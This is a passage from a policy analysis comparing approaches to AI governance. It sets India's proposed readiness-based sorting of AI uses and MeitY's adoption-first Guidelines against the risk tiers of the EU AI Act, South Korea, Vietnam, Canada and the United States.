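Nothing in the order prevents AIGEG from adopting the missing principles as its own working rules. Nageswaran is well placed to propose this, although he holds only one of its ten seats.

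### Objections and replies

Some early reactions to the Survey were friendly. An industry figure in Entrepreneur India's *Economic Survey 2025-26 Outlines India's Approach to AI and the Way Forward* expected AI to create more meaningful and dignified work, not just replace jobs. Deccan Herald's *AI moment India must choose pragmatism over hype*, an opinion column, supported sequencing but warned that strict compliance rules would stifle experiments by India's start-ups. The more serious objections come from people writing about AI adoption in general, and from the Survey itself.

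One objection to deferring AI uses is that poor people would wait longer for useful services. If a clinic has no specialist, even a mediocre screening tool may be better than nothing. Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026) reports that Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, argued in October 2026 that India should spread existing AI applications across the economy. He wasn't responding to the proposal for a three-way sort, but his advice fits badly with deferring many uses.

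The Survey partly answers this point by supporting many of the same applications. It describes farming networks that have improved market access for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states, and sensors that give landslide warnings in the Himalayas. It also calls on the national AI programme to help such projects grow. These projects mostly provide services people lacked before, so they displace few workers and would do well on labour adjustment. But they could still fail on data or skills, particularly in poor districts, and the Survey makes no exception for cases where the alternative is no service at all.

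Another objection is that pacing protects today's jobs at the expense of growth. The Survey itself raises this when it warns of firms stuck at low productivity. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), published four months before the Survey, estimates that faster AI adoption could supply 30–35% of the extra growth India needs to meet its development goals. The think tank's chief executive sits on AIGEG, so the group includes a likely advocate for each side. Pacing could also be unfair, because people with office jobs are usually better off than informal workers, who might have to pay higher prices so that those jobs survive.

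The Survey replies that India should slow job losses only while it prepares people for other work. But the Survey sets no time limit, so employers and workers who benefit from a deferral can always argue that the country needs another year. Setting an end date for each deferral, which AIGEG could extend only by publishing new evidence, would solve much of this problem.

The last objection is that officials are bad at choosing technologies. Until 1991, many Indian firms needed a government licence to open a factory, expand it or make a new product, and the system often protected established firms from competition. AI changes faster than most of the products those officials dealt with. The Survey also accepts that compliance has fixed costs, which are hardest on small firms.

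The Survey recommends relying mainly on incentives. Companies that met certain obligations would get access to government data, public contracts and "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. The Survey proposes this for its rules on data and accountability, but AIGEG could use the same approach for readiness. Officials would then mostly decide what the state buys and supports, which they have to do anyway. The Survey also recommends registering AI products and requiring transparency reports, so that the government can track how fast AI is spreading. These measures would burden companies more than incentives would, but they needn't require companies to get anyone's permission.

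Relying on incentives is a good reply to people who fear a new licensing system, but it makes pacing much weaker. A private insurer that wants to replace its claims staff may not need government data or a public contract, so it would lose little by ignoring a "defer" label. Incentives would have the most influence over public clinics, schools and farm services, where AI displaces few workers, and the least over the private offices where Nageswaran's concern about jobs is strongest.

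## The case for fast adoption with few prior checks

The Guidelines, which the IT ministry published five months before it created AIGEG, take a different approach from the Survey. They recommend that firms and public bodies start using AI widely and that regulators correct harms as they appear, mostly under existing laws. Several ministers and the main industry body hold some version of this view. Few of them oppose every prior check, but they want checks to be rare and to follow evidence of harm.

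### The seven principles

B. Ravindran, who now sits on TPEC, chaired the committee that drafted MeitY's Guidelines. The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

- Trust is the Foundation: people won't adopt AI that they distrust.
- People First: humans should keep final control as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: governance should actively encourage adoption.
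- Fairness and Equity: systems should not discriminate, least of all against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: a firm's responsibility depends on its role, the risk and the care it should take.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where this is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

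The third principle matters most for the pace of adoption. Under it, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read literally, it applies only when benefits and harms look about equal. But officials often have little evidence about either, and the principle then favours going ahead unless someone makes the case for waiting. By contrast, the Survey's first principle requires whoever proposes a major deployment to show that it would bring a net benefit.

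### Correcting harms under existing law

The committee wanted each sector's regulator to govern uses of AI in its field, and nobody to regulate the underlying technology. An annex to the Guidelines lists which statutes cover which harms. For example, consumer law covers misleading advertisements for an AI service, and the data protection act covers training a model on personal data without consent. The committee advised regulators to choose the least burdensome tool that works and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

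It added voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, self-certification and reports on risk. Firms that adopt them might get technical help, an official endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes. Regulators could make some of the measures compulsory as the industry matures.

Jitin Prasada, now AIGEG's vice chair, confirmed this approach in a statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025. India did not need a new "horizontal" AI law (one covering every sector) at that stage, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reports that S. Krishnan had said three days earlier that the government would avoid new AI laws unless "absolutely necessary".

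Prasada also said that the Guidelines do not allow "unrestricted deployment" of high-risk systems, but in the same statement he said that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. It is hard to see what in the Guidelines would restrict deployment. Any restriction would then depend on whether a sector already has a strong regulator. Banking has the central bank, but school-attendance software run by a state government has no obvious equivalent.

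Existing law has gaps too. The annex lists four statutes as relevant to discrimination by AI hiring tools. They protect disabled people, transgender people, women, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The list is illustrative, but none of the four targets discrimination by religion or region. The committee itself noted that software for reading medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, and asked for a review of the law against sex selection.

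Its remedy was to amend particular laws where they fall short. The government has since taken a similar approach to deepfakes, issuing binding rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act of 2000. These took effect on 20 February 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. But officials have become less sure that such changes are enough. Krishnan said in July that India might need a dedicated law (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*), and Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper in October.

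More basically, regulators can act only against people who break the law. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with software, and gives them the notice and pay they are due, has done nothing illegal. Job loss from automation is also missing from the committee's six categories of risk, which are malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security. On jobs, the case for fast adoption therefore depends almost entirely on new work appearing.

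### Learning about risk from incidents

The committee wanted India to classify risks using evidence of harm in India, rather than copy another country's list. It proposed a national database where firms, public bodies and individuals could report AI incidents. Firms would not face penalties for what they reported, since the aim would be to learn what goes wrong and why. Officials would then use patterns in the reports to decide which uses need extra safeguards.

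The incident database should catch problems that a foreign list would miss, such as a voice service that fails speakers of one dialect. But officials can learn from a harm only after someone has suffered it and someone has reported it. A new use starts with no recorded incidents, and an old one may have none because it is safe or because its victims stayed silent. The database would usefully supplement prior assessment, but it would be a poor replacement where a single failure could kill people.

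### Ministers and industry

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Vaishnaw argued that the returns from AI come from using it in businesses and raising productivity, not from very large models alone, according to The Manufacturing Frontier's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*. He expected India to become the world's biggest supplier of AI services. Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* reports that he also said models with 20 to 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can do "95% of the work" that creates economic value.

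If he is right, India can afford to spread AI quickly, because models of that size are fairly cheap to run. The worry about jobs is then also more serious, because a firm could automate a lot of office work at low cost.

Piyush Goyal, the commerce and industry minister, said in June that AI would ultimately create jobs in India, according to Free Press Journal's *‘AI Will Become Job Creator For India, Not A Threat’*. He compared AI to the Y2K problem, when firms around the world paid programmers, many of them Indian, to repair software that could not handle the year 2000. The comparison is weak because those repairs needed a lot of human programming, much of which AI can now do. Goyal did name some sources of new work, including building AI applications and defending against hackers. He also complained that 99% of ChatGPT use in India merely replaces Google. If so, India's experience up to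 June is little guide to how deeper use will affect jobs.

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, repeats a forecast that AI will add 4.7 million technology jobs in India by 2027. Even if that proves correct, it is about seven months' worth of the eight million extra jobs a year that Nageswaran says the country needs, and it appears to count only jobs gained. The report also repeats a forecast that AI would add up to $500 billion to India's economy by 2025, though that year had already ended, which is a reason to doubt its other numbers.

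NASSCOM, which has a seat on TPEC, praised the Guidelines for putting coordination ahead of control and leaving sector regulators in the lead, according to The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* reports that NASSCOM called the line about not needing a separate AI law a near-verbatim reflection of its own position. This praise came before the order, so it doesn't cover the three-way sort.

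ACT, a trade body for small developers in India and abroad, responded to the plan in a letter to AIGEG on 16 July, *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). It supported sequencing that considers both readiness and risk. It asked AIGEG to make the classification transparent and evidence-based, limit it to intended and reasonably expected uses, and review it regularly. It also wanted clear criteria for moving from a pilot to wider use, so that small firms would have the confidence to invest. It mainly feared uncertainty, arguing that developers over-filter their products or withdraw features when they can't tell what the rules allow.

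So at least one industry group can tolerate having AI uses classified in advance. Small firms may even prefer a published "pilot" label with known conditions to a vague legal risk.

### What waiting costs

Supporters of fast adoption can argue that deferring a use does harm that nobody records. There may be an inquiry if a patient dies after a clinic installs faulty software, but nobody will connect a tuberculosis death to AIGEG's decision to defer software that would have caught the disease. Economists have long made the same point about drug regulators, who get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. The proposed incident database would have the same bias because it would record only the harms of AI in use.

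Delay can do real harm, but immediate deployment isn't always better. Suppose a state could put screening software into all its clinics. In this invented example, there is a 75% chance that the software finds 200 extra tuberculosis cases a year, and a 25% chance that it leads staff to miss 100 cases a year they would otherwise have found. The average gain is 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 100, or 125 cases a year. If the state can tell whether the software helps, and drops it if it doesn't, the average gain rises to 0.75 × 200, or 150.

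| Policy over ten years | Calculation | Average gain in cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Defer for a year, then deploy everywhere and never check | 9 × 125 | 1,125 |
| Deploy everywhere now and never check | 10 × 125 | 1,250 |
| Pilot in a tenth of clinics for a year, then decide | 12.5 + 9 × 150 | 1,362.5 |
| Deploy everywhere now, check after a year, drop it if bad | 125 + 9 × 150 | 1,475 |

Waiting a year without learning anything is the worst policy. Deploying everywhere is the best, but only if the state checks the results and can still withdraw the software. After a full rollout, checking is harder because no clinics remain for comparison, and withdrawal is harder because staff may have stopped practising the old method. If the checks never happen, the pilot is better than full deployment.

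### Whether readiness comes from use

A second argument is that a country becomes ready for AI by using it. There is good evidence that use provides some of the data a country needs. Chandrashekar and colleagues could measure how badly software transcribes farmers' questions because farmers were already asking Farmer.Chat those questions. Health workers probably learn to spot a system's mistakes faster by using it than in a classroom, and courts can't settle who is liable until somebody sues. NASSCOM made a related point in June, calling experience of deploying technology in resource-constrained places essential to rules that are "workable on the ground", according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026).

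Deploying AI builds readiness only if someone records and corrects the errors. A farm-advice service automatically logs farmers' questions, but its operators won't learn that a crop died unless someone goes back to ask. The argument is also weak for labour adjustment, because automating call centres does not train workers for other jobs, such as nursing.

Some shortages also hold back AI before it is used. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, described the supply of Indian data as a bottleneck for deploying AI. They also predicted, with high confidence, that developers would keep building Indian-language models and applications but that few people would adopt them. They wrote this in February, before AIGEG existed and before India had a "defer" label, so their prediction did not depend on the label. Lifting prior checks alone would therefore do little for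 adoption. The committee behind the Guidelines attributed slow uptake in farming, education and health to poor infrastructure and limited access to resources, and recommended subsidised computing and loans for small firms.

The case for fast adoption is a strong argument against deferring an AI use outright, but a much weaker one against trying it in a few districts first, because a pilot is itself a form of use.

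### What officials can see

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can never gather all the knowledge spread among the people doing the work. On this view, a district nurse knows better than a committee in Delhi whether a screening device helps her. The Guidelines support this point, reporting that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or oversee deployment.

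But fast adoption also has that weakness, because it relies on regulators, who are officials too, to notice and correct harms. Their task is easier, though, because they have a real case to examine instead of a forecast.

Users also miss problems that officials can see. Suppose software raises missed tuberculosis cases from two to three per 1,000 screenings. A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year would miss one extra case and put it down to bad luck. A health department that followed up patients from 500 such clinics would find 1,500 missed cases where it expected about 1,000, far too large a difference to be chance.

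The user of an AI system is often not the person it assesses. A bank knows whether its loan software saves money, but much less about the applicants it wrongly turned away, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

### People who cannot easily complain

Harms are hardest to correct afterwards when the injured person is poor or doesn't know that software made the decision. A widow whose pension stops may have to work out why, travel to an office, lose a day's pay and argue with a clerk who can't explain the result. If she gives up, the error goes unrecorded, so the harm from deploying AI can be as easy to miss as the harm from deferring it.

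Assam's attendance system for schools shows how this could happen. The Standing Committee reported that the system had identified and removed 400,000 "ghost students", pupils who exist only on paper, and so saved money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. The committee's description gives no figure for real children removed by mistake. If, for illustration, 1% of the removals were wrong, 4,000 children would have lost their place on the register, and young children are unlikely to appeal. There may have been few such errors or none, but without an error rate nobody can tell how much of the saving came from wrongly stopped benefits.

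The government accepts that redress is weak. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary of the Guidelines notes that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain. The committee wanted every organisation that deploys AI to provide a complaints channel in several languages. That would help, but each organisation would be judging its own system, and Prasada had ruled out any new appeals mechanism under the Guidelines.

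A supporter of fast adoption could reply that India should fix redress instead of deferring useful services. Paper registers also contain errors and fraud, and the people harmed by them have trouble complaining too. One sensible rule would be to keep paying a benefit until an official has confirmed the software's finding and the recipient has had a chance to respond. This would protect most people at modest cost. But the rule is itself a prior check, because it has to be in place before the system starts.

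### Where the two views agree

Neither side wants a general licensing law requiring permission for every AI product. The Guidelines discourage mandatory approvals, and the Survey relies mainly on incentives. Aryan reports that AIGEG favoured a unified legal framework for AI companies, but such a framework could impose duties on companies without requiring prior permission.

Both sides also want pilots, though of somewhat different kinds. In a sandbox under the Guidelines, a developer gets reasonable legal immunity in return for publishing what it tested, which safeguards it used and what risks it saw. The Survey's "pilot" category is for uses the country isn't yet ready to adopt widely. A single trial could serve both purposes if it had a comparison group and published its results. ACT warned that heavy reporting duties could shut small firms out of sandboxes, so the government might have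 to pay for some of the measurement.

The two sides disagree about uses for which there is little evidence. Supporters of readiness tests would start with a pilot, while supporters of fast adoption would deploy and watch for harm. The screening example suggests that the choice should depend on how quickly officials could detect a failure and how easily they could undo it. Neither the Guidelines nor the order includes a test for either.

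## The case for sorting AI by risk of harm

Risk tiers are legal classes that group AI uses by the harm they could do, with heavier duties for uses that could do more harm. Some AI failures are hard to detect and even harder to undo, so supporters of risk tiers want lawmakers to identify the uses that could fail this badly and put duties on the firms behind them before anyone is hurt. The fullest example of this approach is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

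### Why duties should follow harm

In recital 26, one of the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the Act, EU lawmakers committed to fitting the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) that only systems that pose "significant risks to health, safety, or fundamental rights" belong in the high-risk class.

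The same check can be worthwhile for one use of AI and wasteful for another. Suppose one hiring tool in ten has a flaw that makes it wrongly reject 1,000 applicants a year, and a €20,000 check finds the flaw half the time. On average, the check prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50, wrongful rejections a year, at a cost of €400 each. The same check on software that recommends songs would also cost €20,000, but would only spare a few listeners some bad recommendations.

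Competition is unlikely to fix a flawed hiring tool, because applicants can't choose which software an employer uses, and employers rarely find out which good candidates they lost. Neither group is likely to complain to the developer, who could have found the flaw before putting the tool on sale.

Supporters also want firms to know their duties in advance. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a chapter on the Act's bans, calls the approach top-down because legislators assessed the risk themselves rather than leaving others to judge it case by case. A start-up that plans to sell exam-grading software can look up the software's tier before building it. Under India's Guidelines, which rely more on reports of actual harm, the same start-up might face new duties after a rival's product fails.

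### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, as the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law, shows:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation to similar effect
- "social scoring", which rates people on their behaviour or personality and leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
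- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as face images, to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for police work, with some exceptions

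Police may still use live identification to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in some serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

Most of the bans depend on how and where people use a system. A manager who uses software to read the emotions of staff breaks the law, but a shop does not break it by using the same software on customers, though the software then counts as high-risk.

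The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to the Act. The bans, in force since 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A company that sells general image software breaks these bans only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

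The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Firms may have complied, or the authorities may not have been ready. The forum describes enforcement as highly scattered, with several bodies in a country each responsible for particular bans.

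### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online guide to the Act, sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers products already subject to the EU safety rules listed in the Act's Annex I. Under this route, a system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives lifts and toys as examples.

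The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that predicts which floor a lift should wait at would probably fall outside the class, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would stay in it. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the main scheme and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

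The second route is a list of uses in eight areas. The table gives examples from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity, water or road traffic |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading work, detecting cheating in tests |
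| Employment | Filtering job applications, monitoring staff, deciding promotions and dismissals |
| Essential services | Deciding eligibility for benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and elections | Helping judges to apply the law, influencing how people vote |

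A system on this list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Software could qualify if it sorts job applications by date, but not if it ranks the applicants. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

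The developer makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the authorities its reasons if they ask.

### What providers must do before sale

The Act puts most of the duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to:

- run a process for finding and reducing risks
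- check the quality of the data it uses to train and test the system
- write technical documentation and instructions for the organisations that will use it
- build in automatic record-keeping and a way for people to oversee the system
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for keeping the product up to standard
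- assess whether the system meets the requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and add the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity
- register the system, if the Act requires it for that kind of use

The requirements mostly concern how the system works and how the provider manages it. A provider does not have to show that the system does more good than harm, which is the test India's Survey proposed for major deployments.

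For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without outside involvement, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps: the provider verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process matches the documentation. In the eighth area, biometrics, the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official technical standards. Products on the first route follow the assessment procedure in their own safety law.

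The firm that profits from a hiring or credit-scoring tool also certifies it. This is the weakest part of the scheme, since an overconfident provider could fill in every form correctly and still miss a flaw. The Commission can later require outside assessment in the other seven areas, but must first consider whether there are enough qualified assessors. A provider that substantially modifies its system must reassess it.

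Outsiders mostly scrutinize AI systems after they are sold. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents to national authorities. People can also complain to those authorities, for example an applicant who suspects that software treated her unfairly. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, which reproduces parts of the law, people can obtain an explanation of certain individual decisions that rely on systems in Annex III.

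### Transparency, and uses with few duties

Some systems do little harm as long as people know AI is involved. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it's obvious. Providers of software that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated.

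Organisations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, have duties too. They must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is being used to detect their emotions or categorise them by biometric data. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

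The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* treat transparency risk as one of four risk categories, but the categories overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is subject to transparency duties and would also be high-risk, while one that answers questions about train times is subject only to transparency duties.

Everything else, such as a spam filter or an AI opponent in a video game, falls into the lowest category. The Act adds almost no duties for these uses, though other laws apply. Every provider and deployer must still take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty so that no firm has to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

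The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because their developers can't know every use in advance. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and comply with copyright law, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act*. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties.

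### Fines

The maximum fines depend on the breach. The table draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and, for general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
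| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

Large firms face whichever amount is higher, while small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower for the first three rows. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for a banned practice, while one with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €700,000. Each country decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies. This is an important gap because the state carries out many of the high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits and asylum claims.

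### Late standards and the new dates

The high-risk rules are the centre of the Act, and they don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The Omnibus, which lawmakers signed on 8 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and guidance, and countries that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A provider has to make its system suitably accurate, but the law can't give one error rate that suits both exam grading and border control. A standard turns the requirement into tests an engineer can run, and a firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies. Without standards, each firm would have had to guess what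 the authorities would accept.

There was also a political reason for the change. The European Commission presented the proposal, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), as part of a wider programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation.

Critics can fairly say that lawmakers promised certainty and then moved the dates less than a month before the rules were due to start. Firms that had prepared early had spent money too soon, while those that had ignored the law lost nothing. Supporters can reply that unclear duties would have been worse than late ones, and that the new dates are fixed. Until then, the people these systems assess lack the protection of the new rules, though data protection and discrimination laws still cover them.

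The delay also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. The rules won't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one copy before then exempts every later copy of the same model. A developer could sell its first hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling an unchanged version for years. The exemption may cover fewer systems in practice, because most AI firms update their software often. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

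As a result, no one can yet tell whether the main duties in the world's most complete system of risk tiers prevent harm. The arguments for the system rest on its design and on experience with other product safety laws.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its upper tier, "high-impact AI", covers systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending. Firms responsible for these systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

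Unlike the EU's law, South Korea's has no list of banned practices. Its maximum fine is also far lower, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large company could easily pay such a fine and carry on, so compliance will depend more on firms' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk tiers. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, lawful rights or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems before release. Systems that were already running have a year to comply, or 18 months if they are in healthcare, education or finance.

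### Canada's four impact levels

Two other governments apply a similar idea to their own use of AI, where they can set conditions without regulating private firms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments' new systems since April 2020, and the government revised it in June 2025. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score and an impact level.

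| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Up to 25% |
| II | Moderate, short-term and likely to be reversible | 26–50% |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Above 75% |

The levels take account of rights, health, economic interests and the environment, and of whether a department could undo the harm. Software can make a decision without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

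If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment cuts the project's impact score by 15%. A project that scored 54%, for example, would drop from level III to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. This gives departments a good reason to take precautions, but it is also a little perverse, because consulting experts and writing better documentation wouldn't make a wrongly refused benefit any easier to restore.

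### The American category and its pilots

The US federal government uses one upper category, "high-impact AI", which the White House budget office defined in an April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

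Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements. After that, an agency was supposed to stop using any system that did not meet them, unless its chief AI officer had granted a waiver.

An agency can run a pilot without meeting all the requirements if it keeps the pilot small and short, has its chief AI officer certify and track it, and lets people opt in or out where possible. It should still follow the requirements as far as is practical. A pilot is supposed to show which safeguards a system needs, so it makes some sense not to demand them all at the start. But the first people to deal with an untested system then get less protection than everyone who comes later. Being able to opt out helps, unless the alternative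 is a much slower service.

The EU also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, under a written plan. The Omnibus extended this to many products and gave each country until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox. Article 5's bans apply during these tests. In both places, "pilot" describes a stage of testing, and a high-risk use stays high-risk while officials or firms try it out, whereas in India's scheme "pilot" would itself be a class.

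### What compliance costs

The most common complaint about risk tiers is that they are expensive. European lawmakers admitted in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected, but they attributed this to the delays rather than the duties themselves.

Early cost estimates depended heavily on whether a firm already had a quality management system. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking the system would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of its value. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, working for the Commission, estimated that a firm without a quality management system would have to spend a further €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

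The larger figure is a fixed cost, so it hurts small firms most. If the system costs €200,000, a firm that sells 1,000 copies of its software pays €200 a copy, while a firm that sells ten pays €20,000 a copy and may decide not to enter the market. A large company might welcome rules that keep out small rivals.

The Omnibus partly addresses this criticism by now letting small and medium-sized firms use simpler documentation and a simpler quality management system. Firms whose products fall outside the high-risk class avoid these costs entirely. The estimates also cover only what firms spend. A full comparison would include the losses of people denied a job or a loan by a faulty system, but nobody has good figures for those.

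### Lists that go out of date

A fixed list can cover only the harms that lawmakers thought of. The Act adopted in 2024 did not ban AI that creates fake intimate images. Lawmakers had to pass another regulation to add that ban, and such apps were already in wide use by the time it applied.

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is easier to change. The Commission can amend it, as Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows, but can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. A companion chatbot that worsened a teenager's depression would be hard to fit into any of these areas. Article 5 might cover the worst cases, since it bans exploiting people's age in harmful ways. Otherwise the victim's family would have to rely on other laws.

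The list also omits harms by design. The employment entries protect people whom software hires, monitors or dismisses, but not those whom it replaces.

Canada avoids some of these problems by asking questions instead of listing uses. Its questionnaire works for any automated decision, including kinds that officials hadn't imagined when they wrote it. But it is less predictable than a list, because a department can't be sure of its level until it has described the whole project and answered the questions. The US government combines the two approaches, with a general definition and a list of presumptions, which is probably the better model for a country that expects AI to change quickly.

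### Borderline cases

Even with a list, firms can find it hard to tell which tier an AI use belongs in. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research body, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under drafts of the Act. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. Lawmakers later added the exemption for modest tasks, which settled some of the unclear cases but created others.

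In a public health example from the European Commission, a system that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammograms, is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that high-risk entry, subject to conditions on how officials use its output. The distinction makes legal sense because only the first system can deny someone a service. But the second could still overlook a woman who needed a scan, and she might go without it just as if she had been denied.

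The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with a full list of examples by 2 February 2026. It published drafts in May and took comments until 23 June, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI*. The law firm advises most businesses to treat the drafts as a roadmap, but notes that even the final version won't bind anyone until the EU's highest court endorses it.

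Doubtful cases matter more because providers classify themselves and save money by choosing the lower tier. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 million would have to spend €200,000 to comply. Its maximum fine for breaking a provider's duties is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. If the firm considered only money, it would comply only if it expected at least a two-in-three chance of being caught and fined the full amount. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may worry the firm more than the fine.

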